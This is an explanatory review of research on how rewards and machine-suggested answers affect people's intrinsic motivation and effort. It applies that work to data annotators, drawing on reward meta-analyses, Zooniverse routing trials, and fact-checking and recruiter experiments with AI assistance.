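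Under this definition, a rise in output doesn't rule out motivation crowding-out. Frey and Jegen concluded that the effect is real and can sometimes outweigh the attraction of the money. In one of their examples, about 51% of surveyed Swiss residents said they would accept hosting a nuclear waste facility, but only 25% did when the question included compensation. The survey measured what people said they would do, which is weaker evidence than what parents did at the day-care centres.

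### How could a reward reduce interest?

Lepper and colleagues based their explanation on the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory. It holds that people partly work out their own attitudes by observing what they do and under what circumstances, especially when their feelings are weak or unclear. A child who draws without a reward can conclude that they like drawing. If the child draws to get a certificate, the certificate is enough to explain the behaviour, so the child gives less credit to enjoyment and sees less reason to draw when no certificate is on offer. This is called "overjustification" because the behaviour has more justification than it needs. A surprise award does no harm because it can't have been the reason the child started.

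The evidence that rewards reduce interest is stronger than the evidence that people infer they acted for the reward. Kruglanski, Alon and Lewis (1972) found that children who received prizes enjoyed games less, but a week later only 2 of 36 rewarded children named the prize as their reason for playing. The effect also appears in children who seem too young for such reasoning. Ryan and colleagues describe an experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello with toddlers about 20 months old, who at first helped an adult pick up dropped objects nearly 90% of the time. Some then received a reward each time they helped, a cube that operated a jingling toy. In a later test without rewards, these toddlers helped less often than those who had received praise or no response.

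Deci's explanation became cognitive evaluation theory. It assumes that people need to feel autonomous, meaning that they act by their own choice, and competent. If someone sees a payment as the reason they are doing a task, they feel controlled, and their intrinsic motivation falls. If they see it as a sign that they are good at the task, they feel more competent, and their intrinsic motivation rises. A reward can do both, so the net result depends on which effect is stronger.

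The theory explains why praise usually has a different effect from money. It also predicts that controlling praise, such as telling someone they did well and "should" keep it up, will help less, and later experiments supported this. Rosenfield, Folger and Adelman (1980) tested the part of the theory about competence with 188 female students playing a word game. Some were told that their pay reflected how good they were, and others were paid only for the amount they completed. When pay reflected skill, the students who were paid more kept playing longer afterwards, but when it did not, those who were paid less kept playing longer.

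A weakness of cognitive evaluation theory is that it can explain almost any result after the fact, because the same payment can feel controlling or encouraging. A proper test has to measure these feelings as well as intrinsic motivation. Several experiments that measured both found changes in intrinsic motivation without the expected changes in how competent people felt or what they saw as the cause of their behaviour.

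Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed an explanation in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003) that does not depend on a change in taste or a need for autonomy. In their model, the person offering the reward knows more about the task than the person doing it, so the offer reveals information. For example, a parent who promises money for an hour's piano practice may lead a child to suspect that practising is unpleasant.

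A simplified example shows why a rational employer might offer a reward that has this effect. Suppose a task gives a worker satisfaction worth 5, but the effort subtracts either 2 or, if the task is hard, 6. The employer knows which it is, but the worker has only a 50% chance of noticing that a hard task is hard before starting it.

1. An employer with an easy task offers no bonus, because workers will do it anyway.
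2. An employer with a hard task who offers no bonus loses the half of workers who notice. A bonus of just over 1 persuades everyone, and is worth paying if the finished task is worth more than about 2 to the employer.
3. Workers who understand this take any bonus as a sign that the task is hard. They accept, since satisfaction plus the bonus just covers the effort.
4. If the employer later offers the same task without a bonus, they all refuse, including those who would otherwise not have noticed that it was hard.

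The bonus increases effort while it lasts and reduces it afterwards, as in Deci's puzzle experiment. The employer would have no reason to pay the bonus if it didn't increase effort in the short run. The later fall in effort should disappear if workers already know how hard the task is, or know that the employer doesn't know. This makes the explanation less convincing for the children who had already spent time drawing with the pens before anyone offered them a certificate, unless they were still unsure how much they liked drawing with them.

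### The dispute over the size of the effect

Cameron and Pierce (1994), in *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation*, statistically combined the results of 96 studies that compared rewarded and unrewarded groups. They found that rewards did not reduce intrinsic motivation overall and that praise increased it. The only negative effect appeared when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing a task. Cameron and Pierce called this effect minimal and, in a response to critics, "highly circumscribed and easily avoided".

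Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) reviewed 128 studies and came to a different conclusion. Their results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals typically differ from one another. A negative number means that rewarded people showed less interest afterwards.

| Reward | Later free-choice activity | Self-reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| Praise or other positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.31 |
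| Reward for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Reward for completing it | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Reward for performing well | −0.28 | No significant effect |
| Unexpected tangible reward | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Reward unrelated to the task | No significant effect | No significant effect |

An effect of −0.40 is moderate. If activity in both groups follows a bell curve, a random person rewarded for working on the task would be less active afterwards than a random unrewarded person about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the reward had no effect. Rewards for working on a task or completing it had less than half as large an effect on people's reported interest as on their activity. This may be because people are poor judges of their own motivation, or because time spent on a task in an experiment also reflects other things, such as boredom or a wish to please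 the experimenter.

The average effect of performance-based rewards obscures a large difference between participants who got the full reward and those who got less. The biggest fall in the analysis, −0.88, came from studies in which some participants performed too poorly to get the full reward. These participants could infer from their smaller reward that they had not done very well, so the reward both controlled them and gave them negative feedback about their competence. An experiment that gives everyone the full reward for good performance leaves out this negative feedback, but a real bonus scheme would include it.

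The two analyses used many of the same experiments, but they classified and combined them differently. Cameron and Pierce included dull tasks in their averages, which pulls the average effect towards zero. Cognitive evaluation theory predicts that rewards do no harm on such tasks, because people have little interest to lose. Deci, Koestner and Ryan also reported mistaken values and misclassified studies in Cameron and Pierce's analysis. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), they called it seriously flawed and its conclusions incorrect.

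Both sides found that praise tends to help and that expected tangible rewards for simply doing a task reduce later activity. They disagreed about how much this reduction matters and whether it also occurs with rewards for good performance. Ryan and colleagues say that the 1999 analysis met no significant challenge. But Ryan was one of its authors, and Cameron, Banko and Pierce again defended rewards in a new analysis in 2001. The 1999 analysis provides stronger evidence for an effect on interesting tasks because it separates them from dull ones. But its averages may be somewhat too high, because small experiments that find an effect are easier to publish than those that don't.

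### Later tests, and performance as opposed to interest

Later experiments have reproduced the basic pattern with new tasks. Murayama and colleagues (2010) had 28 people in Japan play a game of trying to stop a stopwatch at exactly five seconds. Half expected money for each success. The others expected none but received a comparable amount afterwards. When left alone, those who had expected money played less than the others. Brain scans in a later unpaid session also showed that their response to success had weakened in the striatum, a region involved in processing rewards. The study was a better-controlled version of Deci's puzzle experiment, with a sample that was hardly any larger.

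A fall in interest does not necessarily lead to worse work. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, combined the results of 183 studies with more than 212,000 participants in total. Intrinsic motivation was linked to better performance whether or not people also had incentives, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.45. The link was weaker when incentives depended directly on performance. Intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted its quantity. These are mostly correlations, so they do not show how much quality would fall if a reward reduced someone's interest. People may also enjoy a task more because they are good at it.

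Field experiments give more direct evidence about performance under pay. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2020) reviewed more than 100 tests and ran their own in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?* Paying people for enjoyable work improved their performance. Withdrawing pay that people had come to expect could make them perform worse than if they had never received it. Part of the drop after a reward ends may therefore come from disappointment rather than lost interest in the task. Deci's puzzle experiment can't separate these explanations, because the students learned just before the final session that the money had run out. Disappointment is a less obvious explanation for the nursery-school result, because those children received the award they expected and had no particular reason to expect another.

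Rewards can also work in an ordinary workplace. Gibbs, Neckermann and Siemroth (2017), in *A Field Experiment in Motivating Employee Ideas*, studied a technology company that rewarded employees whose suggestions it approved. More employees took part, the quality of ideas rose, and the researchers found no sign that the rewards crowded out intrinsic motivation.

### When to expect the effect

The overjustification effect requires some initial interest in the task, and Lepper and colleagues chose children who already liked the pens. The 2001 analysis by Cameron, Banko and Pierce found that rewards can increase later activity on tasks that people find dull. An incentive may get someone to try an activity long enough to become good at it and then enjoy it.

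To reduce interest, the reward also has to be tangible, and people must expect it while they are doing the task. Money and certificates promised in advance meet these conditions, while surprise gifts and most praise do not. Whether the reward depends on the task also matters, since students whom Deci paid just for attending kept their interest. The 1999 analysis found larger losses among children than among college students. Few of the experiments involved adults doing their regular jobs.

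The classic experiments measure interest after the reward has stopped, so they provide little evidence about someone who is paid for every item, as most annotators are, and whose pay continues. In Deci's second session, the paid students spent over 100 seconds more on the puzzles during the break than the unpaid ones. The main evidence that performance worsens while a reward is still in place comes from the experiments with tiny commissions and payments per answer, and in those the drop shrank or disappeared when the pay was higher.

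## Does a machine label weaken an annotator's motivation?

The experiments with puzzles and felt-tip pens tested expected rewards, so they give no reason to expect that suggested labels will make annotators enjoy their work less. A suggested label makes the task easier, but it isn't a reward, and the annotator earns the same for each item unless the employer changes the rate. Pay may have reduced some annotators' interest in the work, but it would have done so without the suggested labels.

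Annotators' interest in a task can also fall only if they have some to begin with. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, cite a survey of Mechanical Turk workers in which 41% of Americans and 20% of Indians said they did tasks because they were fun. In an experiment in *Understand the Changes in Motivation at Work*, giving Mechanical Turk workers fewer options and treating their efforts impersonally did not change their autonomous motivation, meaning their wish to do the task because they liked or valued it. The researchers suggest that these workers worked mainly for the money. If so, volunteers and the minority of paid annotators who enjoy the work have the most motivation to lose.

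Scoring annotators against machine labels is closer to the classic experiments. A bonus for agreeing with the machine is an expected reward, and it pressures people to answer a certain way. But any loss of interest would come from the bonus, and a bonus for agreeing with human-written gold labels could have the same effect.

Motivation could fall even without a reward. Deci's cognitive evaluation theory predicts that people lose motivation whenever they feel less in control of what they do or less good at it. Annotators might also stop caring if they think their labels no longer make a difference. There is some evidence on each possibility, mostly from other kinds of work.

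### Less control over the work

In four experiments published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues had 3,562 people do ordinary office tasks, such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and worked alone on the second, while others worked alone on both (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*). After each task, participants rated their sense of control, motivation and boredom. Independent judges scored the work.

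ChatGPT improved the first piece of writing, but when its users then worked alone, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%, according to *Research*, the researchers' own summary, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership. Ratings from people who worked alone throughout stayed fairly steady.

The researchers partly attribute this to a loss of control, since participants felt less in charge of the result when ChatGPT helped to write it. But the timing doesn't fit that explanation very well, because their motivation fell once they were working alone and felt more in control again. If a lack of control were the main cause, motivation should have recovered too. A simpler explanation is that writing an email from scratch feels more tedious to someone who has just had help with a similar task.

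An annotator who finishes a batch with suggested labels and starts one without them would be in a similar position. The effect could be smaller, because ChatGPT took over the composing, which is probably the most interesting part of writing, and annotators don't compose anything. It could also be larger, because most of an annotator's job is deciding which answer is better, and a suggested label does that part. The experiments don't show how much a loss of interest affects the work. People who had used ChatGPT did no better on the second task than those who had not, and Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring* (2025) reports that in some cases they did slightly worse.

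How the work is divided may matter more than whether AI is involved. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* compared several ways of dividing writing tasks between people and AI. It found that giving people a passive role in the early creative stages could lower their satisfaction and the quality of the work, and that better writers might suffer more. If the same is true of annotation, the annotators who most dislike suggested labels may be those whose independent judgement is most valuable.

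### Feeling less competent, and why students gain motivation

A machine that is usually right could make annotators doubt their ability, especially if they see every disagreement on screen. An annotator who loses a point because the machine's gold label is wrong gets false feedback about their competence. In the reward experiments, interest fell most among participants who received negative feedback.

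Research in other workplaces gives little evidence that using AI generally makes people feel less able. *Dual pathways of generative AI use*, a survey of 541 employees, found that those who used generative AI more were more confident in their abilities but less sure what their role was. However, confident people may be quicker to take up AI. These employees also used AI to produce drafts and analyses that they then refined, so they could take more credit for the result than an annotator who accepts a suggested label.

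The strongest evidence that AI can raise motivation comes from education. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 42 studies with a total of 6,059 students. Each study compared students who learned with generative AI to students who learned the same or similar material without it. On average, the AI groups reported motivation 0.76 standard deviations higher and intrinsic motivation 0.55 higher. If scores follow a bell curve, a random student from the AI group would report more motivation than a random student from the other group about 70% of the time.

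The effects that Fang and colleagues report vary widely enough that AI would lower motivation in roughly one setting in seven. The average effect in science courses was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. The analysis compared students only after the teaching had finished, and some studies did not assign them to groups at random, so part of the difference may have existed before the teaching began.

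Even if the average is right, annotators have less to gain than students. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a grammar mistake gets better at something they are trying to learn. *Generative AI and student motivation* (Pan, Abuhassna and Jiang, 2026), a review of 39 articles, found that activities related to competence were the most common. An annotator is producing data for somebody else, and a suggested label usually gives them an answer without an explanation. A suggestion that came with a source and a reason might be more like tutoring, particularly for people labelling in an unfamiliar field.

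The students' results are also compatible with those of Wu and colleagues. The students rated their motivation for a course in which they used AI, while Wu's participants became less motivated on a task they had to do without it. AI could make a course more enjoyable and still make unaided work feel dull.

### Labels that no longer seem to matter

Chandler and Kapelner's experiment is the closest to annotation, because the participants were annotators who did not know that they were taking part in an experiment. The researchers hired 2,471 people from the United States and India on Mechanical Turk to click on the centres of cells in medical images. Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes. Workers earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 for the second and so on down to 2 cents, and could stop after any image.

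One group was told that they were marking tumour cells to help cancer researchers. A second group was told only that they were marking "objects of interest". A third was told the same as the second, and also that the employer was testing its system and would pay them but not save any of their work.

| | Work not saved | No purpose given | Helping cancer researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who labelled at least one image | 72.3% | 76.2% | 80.6% |
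| Workers who labelled five or more | 34.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 61.4% | 65.1% | 67.6% |
| How meaningful workers found the task, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.54 | 4.37 |

A good purpose made people do more work without making them significantly more accurate. The warning made people less careful but did not significantly change how many images they labelled. The accuracy figures in the table count every worker equally. When Chandler and Kapelner counted every image equally, which gives more weight to people who labelled many, the warning reduced accuracy by 7.2 percentage points.

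Workers who received the warning were less accurate, but they did not find the task significantly less meaningful than workers who were told no purpose. Telling workers a purpose made the task feel more meaningful but hardly changed their accuracy. A lost sense of meaning may therefore not explain the carelessness. Chandler and Kapelner suggest a more practical reason. The instructions said that an employer might reject inaccurate work, and workers who knew that nobody would save their clicks had no reason to fear this. The warning therefore removed an incentive as well as a purpose, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The ratings of meaning are also imperfect evidence, because they came only from people who finished the task and answered the survey.

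If the employer usually keeps the machine's label when an annotator disagrees with it, the annotator may feel that their opinion doesn't count. They also have less to gain from checking the label.

Volunteers are unpaid, so their response to a purpose is easier to interpret. *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort* (2019) reports a randomised trial on the largest crowd science platform, where volunteers classify images for researchers. Some volunteers received information about the project's mission and others about the labour it required. Both kinds of information made volunteers more accurate, but they classified fewer images in the same total time, so they spent longer on each one. On Mechanical Turk, purpose had instead increased the number of images workers labelled. The difference may be because Chandler and Kapelner's workers were paid per image, which gave them a reason to put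 any extra enthusiasm into labelling more.

### What happens when a machine removes the dull items

Routing could affect motivation by changing the mix of items that people see. Alex Bowyer studied this at Zooniverse, a website where volunteers help with research. In its Snapshot Serengeti project, volunteers identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras in Tanzania. Waving grass often sets off the cameras, so about 70% of the pictures contain no animals. Removing these blank pictures by machine could save volunteers' time.

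The MICO Project's *Snapshot Serengeti an unexpected discovery* describes an experiment meant to please volunteers by showing them more of their favourite animals. Some people saw 50 random images, while others saw 50 images that included 20 of their two favourite species. The second group classified fewer images and left sooner. The extra animals had cut the share of blank images to about 42%, and Bowyer suspected that this was the reason.

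In a July 2015 experiment, Bowyer randomly gave volunteers different shares of blank pictures: none, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or the usual mix of about 71%. Across the 1,506 site visits reported in the MICO Project's *Blank and non-blank images in Snapshot Serengeti*, people tended to leave sooner when they saw fewer blanks. Those who saw no blanks left significantly earlier than those who saw 80% or the usual mix, but neighbouring groups, such as 20% and 40%, did not differ significantly.

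Bowyer suggests that animals are more exciting when they are rare and unpredictable, like wins on a slot machine. One volunteer compared the search to "panning for gold". A less psychological explanation is that blank pictures are easy, so they give people a rest between harder ones. A reader of Zooniverse's *No animals present* (2016) wrote that their eyes and patience soon wore out when looking for tiny animals on wide plains. If this second explanation is right, removing the blanks made volunteers tired without making them less interested.

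Shorter visits don't necessarily mean fewer useful labels. In the usual mix, about 29 of every 100 pictures show animals, so a volunteer who sees only animals provides as many animal labels in 29 pictures as they would in 100 mixed ones. If a machine can label the blanks reliably, removing them reduces the number of useful labels only when volunteers classify less than about 29% as many pictures as before. Bowyer did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear whether the people who stayed became more or less careful.

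Paid annotators can't leave as freely as volunteers, because leaving costs them money. If routing makes their work more tiring or monotonous, they may stay but become less attentive. The effect would also depend on which items the machine removes. In Snapshot Serengeti, the easy items were the boring ones, but in another project the machine could confidently label some items that annotators enjoy.

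### Training a replacement

Some annotators have a more serious reason to feel discouraged because they believe their labels will eventually put them out of work. The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Of these workers, 36% believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52% believed they were training it to replace other people's.

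The fear became more concrete in August 2025, when more than 200 contractors who rated and rewrote answers for Google's AI products lost their jobs. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) summarises a *WIRED* investigation, in which internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic, which managed the work, was using the raters to train an AI system that could do their job. It was not clear that this system caused the layoffs. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* notes that the system may not have been ready to take over, and many of the workers thought they had lost their jobs for complaining about pay.

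None of these reports measured whether the fear affected the quality of labels. AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that poor working conditions lead to worse AI systems, and their survey found problems that could make labels less accurate. Of the workers who had a time allowance for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. But these problems would cause even motivated annotators to make mistakes.

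Fear of being replaced could also lower or raise quality, since some annotators might stop trying while others might take more care in the hope of being among the last to go. The fear doesn't always make the job unpleasant. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who blamed ChatGPT for the loss of her career and then found work writing model answers and grading criteria for an AI developer. The idea depressed her at first, but she found the work interesting and well paid. She was upset when the project ended without warning within days.

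### An experiment to separate lost motivation from saved effort

Annotators who stop checking suggested labels may have lost interest, or they may have decided that checking an accurate machine isn't worth the effort. Removing the suggestions can help distinguish these explanations, because careful work then earns these annotators as much as it earns people who never saw a suggestion. Those who were only saving effort should start working carefully again, while those who lost interest should remain less careful.

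A researcher could randomly assign annotators to label a first batch with or without machine suggestions, at the same pay. Everyone would then label the same second batch unaided, and the researcher would compare their work with gold labels. Finally, annotators would choose between labelling more items without pay and doing something else.

| | If annotators only saved effort | If they lost motivation |
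|---|---|---|
| Checking of suggested labels in the first batch | Less careful | Less careful |
| Unaided work in the second batch | As careful as the group that never had suggestions | Less careful than that group |
| Unpaid labelling at the end | As much as that group | Less than that group |

Corgnet, Fumagalli and Rezaei (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in the workplace*, registered a trial that includes a similar choice. They plan to have 900 people design a book cover with either ChatGPT or another person, then rate how much they enjoyed the work and how autonomous and competent they felt. Participants will then choose between a similar creative task and a repetitive one. The researchers will vary the length of the repetitive task to measure how strongly people prefer the creative one. The trial has no group that works alone, so it can't show what happens when an employer adds AI to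 work that people used to do by themselves.

Pay for the second batch would need careful planning, because an experiment that paid only a high rate could miss a real loss of motivation. Suppose an annotator can guess between two answers and be right half the time, or spend 1 cent's worth of effort and be right 80% of the time. At 10 cents per correct label, careful work earns an extra 3 cents on average, so the annotator will do it even without enjoying it. At 3 cents per correct label, it earns only an extra 0.9 cents, which is less than the effort is worth to them. An annotator who gets 0.3 cents' worth of enjoyment from doing the job well will still take care, but one who has lost that enjoyment will guess.

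Testing both rates would also help detect a loss of skill. If people who previously had suggestions are less accurate only at the lower rate, they can still do the work but are less willing to. If they are less accurate at both rates, they may be out of practice.

To find out whether annotators care that someone will use their labels, the researcher could tell half of them that the labels will train a model and the other half that the labels are only for testing the software. Both groups would earn the same amount for each label that matched the gold label, so carelessness would reduce everyone's pay equally, which was not true in Chandler and Kapelner's experiment. The researcher should also repeat the unaided batch a day or two later, because the boredom that Wu and colleagues found might last only as long as the contrast with the easier task.

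## How much less do people work when shown the machine's answer?

In a large fact-checking experiment, people who could see a machine's assessment put in roughly a tenth less effort and made more accurate judgements. In an earlier experiment, recruiters with good AI spent about 7% less time than those with none. That experiment also found a much larger loss of effort, nearly 40%, together with worse decisions, but the 40% compares recruiters who had good AI with recruiters who had worse AI.

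### Fact-checking with and without help

Agarwal and colleagues recruited about 3,500 American adults online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each screen showed a statement, a link to a Google search on its subject, and a slider for entering the probability that it was true, where anything above 50% counted as "true". Participants earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and accurate answers also raised their chance of winning $20 in a lottery. After each statement they saw the gold label.

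The machine was OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access. The researchers asked it whether each statement was true or false and compared the probabilities it gave to the two words. They adjusted these figures so that, for example, 70% of the statements given a 70% probability of being true were true. The machine alone was right 73.3% of the time, compared with about 65% for someone who called every statement true.

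The researchers measured effort by timing each statement, recording clicks on the search link, and asking participants whether they had used any outside source. In the first stage, in July 2024, everyone saw the machine's probability. The researchers used the results to design five policies for dividing the work, which 2,000 new participants tried that September. Each person judged eight statements under each policy, in random order.

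| Policy | What people judge and see | Accuracy | Used outside sources | Clicked search link | Seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | Every statement, knowing only that 65% are true | 68.9% | 69% | 42% | 48 |
| Full disclosure | Every statement, with the machine's probability | 72.3% | 63% | 37% | 45 |
| Stoplight | Every statement, with one of three probabilities: 24%, 57% or 81% | 72.5% | 63% | 37% | 45 |
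| Routing with disclosure | Statements that the machine puts between 33% and 69%, with its probability | 74.9% | 27% | 16% | 20 |
| Routing without disclosure | Statements between about 40% and 67%, knowing only that 57% of them are true | 74.7% | 22% | 13% | 16 |

For the two routing policies, the accuracy figures include the machine's labels on the remaining statements, and the effort figures count those statements as taking no effort.

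The first two rows isolate the effect of showing people the machine's answer. People used outside sources 9% less often, clicked the search link 11% less often and spent 8% less time when they saw it. Agarwal and colleagues describe all three falls as between 9% and 11%, but their figures give about 8% for time.

These figures come mainly from comparing the same people under different policies. Under the first policy each person encountered, participants took about 58 seconds per statement whether or not they could see the machine's probability. With only about 400 people per policy, this comparison is too imprecise to rule out a fall of four seconds. People may also have relaxed under later policies partly because they had just done the same work without help.

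Practice affected the time people spent on each statement more than the machine's answers did. With full disclosure, people took 58 seconds per statement when it was the first policy they worked under, but 45 seconds on average. An employer who introduces suggested labels and sees annotators speed up over the following days could easily mistake the effect of practice for a drop in effort caused by the labels.

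People reduced their effort most when the machine was confident. When its probability was above 75%, seeing it cut their time by seven seconds and their use of outside sources by 11 percentage points. When it was between 25% and 75%, the reductions were one second and three percentage points. This fits the checking model, in which people check less when a check is less likely to change the label. Most participants were still far from giving up checking, however.

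### Why full disclosure was best despite the lost effort

Agarwal and colleagues estimated a curve, V(x), to predict how well each policy would work. V(x) is the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see a machine probability of x that the statement is true. Someone who simply followed the machine would be right with probability x when labelling a statement true, and 1 − x when labelling it false.

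| Machine's probability that a statement is true | Accuracy of following the machine | People's accuracy, V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

V(x) already includes the harm from people putting in less effort when they see the machine's answer. If people search less when they see 81%, any resulting mistakes help explain why V(x) is only 79% there. The researchers can therefore find the most accurate policy without knowing how hard people worked.

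They do need to know the shape of the curve, V(x). If it is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it, people who judge every statement do best when they see the machine's exact probability. Suppose the machine gives 57% to two-thirds of a batch and 81% to the rest, an average of 65%. People who see the separate figures are right on 64% of the first group and 79% of the second, or 69% overall. If they know only the average, the curve predicts they will be right 67% of the time.

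Withholding the exact figures could work better if effort dropped sharply at some level of confidence. In the earlier example from Dell'Acqua's model, V(x) is 100% between probabilities of 20% and 80%, where the recruiter investigates. It drops to 80% just outside that range, then rises again. If half the candidates have a probability of 60% and half have 90%, a recruiter who sees these figures investigates only the first half and is right 95% of the time. A recruiter who sees only the average, 75%, investigates every candidate and is always right.

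The fact-checkers' curve had no such drop, and a statistical test found no evidence against convexity. The calculation also assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people see, whether it is exact or an average. This was nearly true. People who knew only that 65% of statements were true were right 68.9% of the time, slightly above the predicted 67.3%. The difference probably arose because statements on which the machine was confident were also slightly easier for people.

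When the machine was confident, people did worse than if they had simply followed it. Reduced effort explains little of this. Participants were also overconfident, as 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true, and 16% of those they rated as certainly true were false. Agarwal and colleagues used a statistical model of how people combined their own evidence with the machine's, and estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Working less when shown the machine's answer made people's own evidence only about 0.1 points less accurate on average, though the loss was 2.7 points when the machine's probability was below 25%.

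Routing avoided many of these mistakes by giving people only the statements on which the machine was not confident. It was 1.6 points more accurate than the machine alone and took people less than half as much time as full disclosure. Showing people the machine's probability on the remaining statements improved accuracy by a further 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. A developer who wants independent labels could therefore withhold the probability with almost no loss of accuracy.

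The labels from full disclosure were more accurate than unaided ones but slightly less accurate than the machine's own. They still contained information that the machine lacked, since a formula combining people's slider answers with the machine's probabilities was right 75.3% of the time. That information is harder to recover from the final true-or-false label alone, because the label also reflects what the person saw on the screen. Unaided assessments were much closer to independent of the machine's, with a correlation between 0.13 and 0.20 among statements with the same gold label.

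### Replacing GPT-4o with a stronger model

The August 2026 version of the paper estimates what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model that summer. The researchers collected its probabilities for 5,000 statements, with web search on, and combined them with the V(x) curve from 2024 instead of having new participants work with the model.

| | GPT-4o, no internet | GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search |
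|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the machine alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Predicted accuracy if people judge every statement with full disclosure | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Predicted accuracy of routing with disclosure | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would still receive about one statement in seven but would add less than half a percentage point to overall accuracy. Most of those statements have probabilities close to 33% or 69%, the ends of the range in which people outperform the machine, so people's advantage on them is small. If people judged every statement, they would overrule correct answers and lower accuracy by more than three percentage points. Sol also gives many more probabilities near 0% and 100%, so people would spend even less time on each statement if they responded as they did in 2024.

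People may contribute less than these estimates suggest. The 2024 participants had an advantage over GPT-4o that they wouldn't have over Sol, because they could search Google and GPT-4o could not. A statement that Sol still gives a 50% chance of being true after a web search is probably harder for people to judge than one that GPT-4o gave 50% from memory.

Errors in the gold labels make Sol look less accurate than it is. The researchers examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the gold label and judged the gold label wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that proportion held across all such disagreements, Sol would be wrong on about 5% of statements instead of nearly 14%, although 20 cases give only a rough estimate.

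### Recruiters with good and bad AI

Dell'Acqua's experiment instead tested whether people work less with a better machine than with a worse one. The 181 participants were freelance recruiters who charged about $40 an hour on average and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 résumés and chose which candidates to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The résumés described people who had taken an international test of adult skills, and their test scores supplied the gold labels.

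Recruiters worked either without AI or with a tool that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and their instructions stated the tool's approximate accuracy. They judged the first four résumés alone and the next eight with any tool they had been assigned, and learned after each decision whether they were right. The main results cover the remaining 32 résumés, for which recruiters received no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

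| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per résumé | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score weighted by confidence, out of 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 85% tool spent 38% less time than those with the 75% tool, which is the source of the "nearly 40%" figure. They also followed the tool's advice about 74% of the time, compared with 53%. But they spent only 7% less time than recruiters without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap arose because recruiters with the worse tool spent 50% more time than those with no tool.

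Effort crowd-out can't explain why recruiters worked longer with a mediocre tool than with no tool. They may have needed time to weigh their own opinion against advice they knew was unreliable. They made about as many clicks as the other groups, so they seem to have opened roughly the same information and spent longer thinking about it. Recruiters who had used AI advice before took the most extra time, about 16 seconds per résumé.

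The evidence that better AI led to worse decisions is weaker. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Dell'Acqua's stronger result was borderline significant and uses a score that gives 10 to a correct decision made with extreme confidence and 1 to a wrong one made with extreme confidence. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from how sure recruiters were instead of how often they were right.

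Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% tool were far less accurate than the tool, so they would have done better by following it every time. Collins also notes that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. They described the better tool as having performed "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the other as having performed "well" with "some". Recruiters may have responded to these words instead of the numbers. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

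### What could explain the different results?

Much of the apparent conflict between the results disappears when the same comparison is made in each experiment. People who saw the output of a reasonably good machine spent 8% less time in the fact-checking experiment and 7% less in the recruiting experiment. In the fact-checking experiment, people also spent about 40% less time on statements the machine was certain were true than on statements it gave a 50% chance of being true. Some of that difference probably reflects easier statements, but it still suggests that effort can depend strongly on how reliable the machine's answer appears, even when seeing an answer makes little difference on average.

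The value of that effort depends on the task. Unaided fact-checkers spent 48 seconds on each statement, often with a search engine, and were right only about 3.5 percentage points more often than someone who called everything true. Working a few seconds less could not have reduced their accuracy much. Extra time also helped the recruiters little, perhaps because a short résumé contains limited information about someone's mathematical ability. Skipping a careful check would do more harm on a task where it reliably settles the answer, such as looking up a Nobel winner. V(x) could then have the sudden drop that makes withholding the machine's answer worthwhile.

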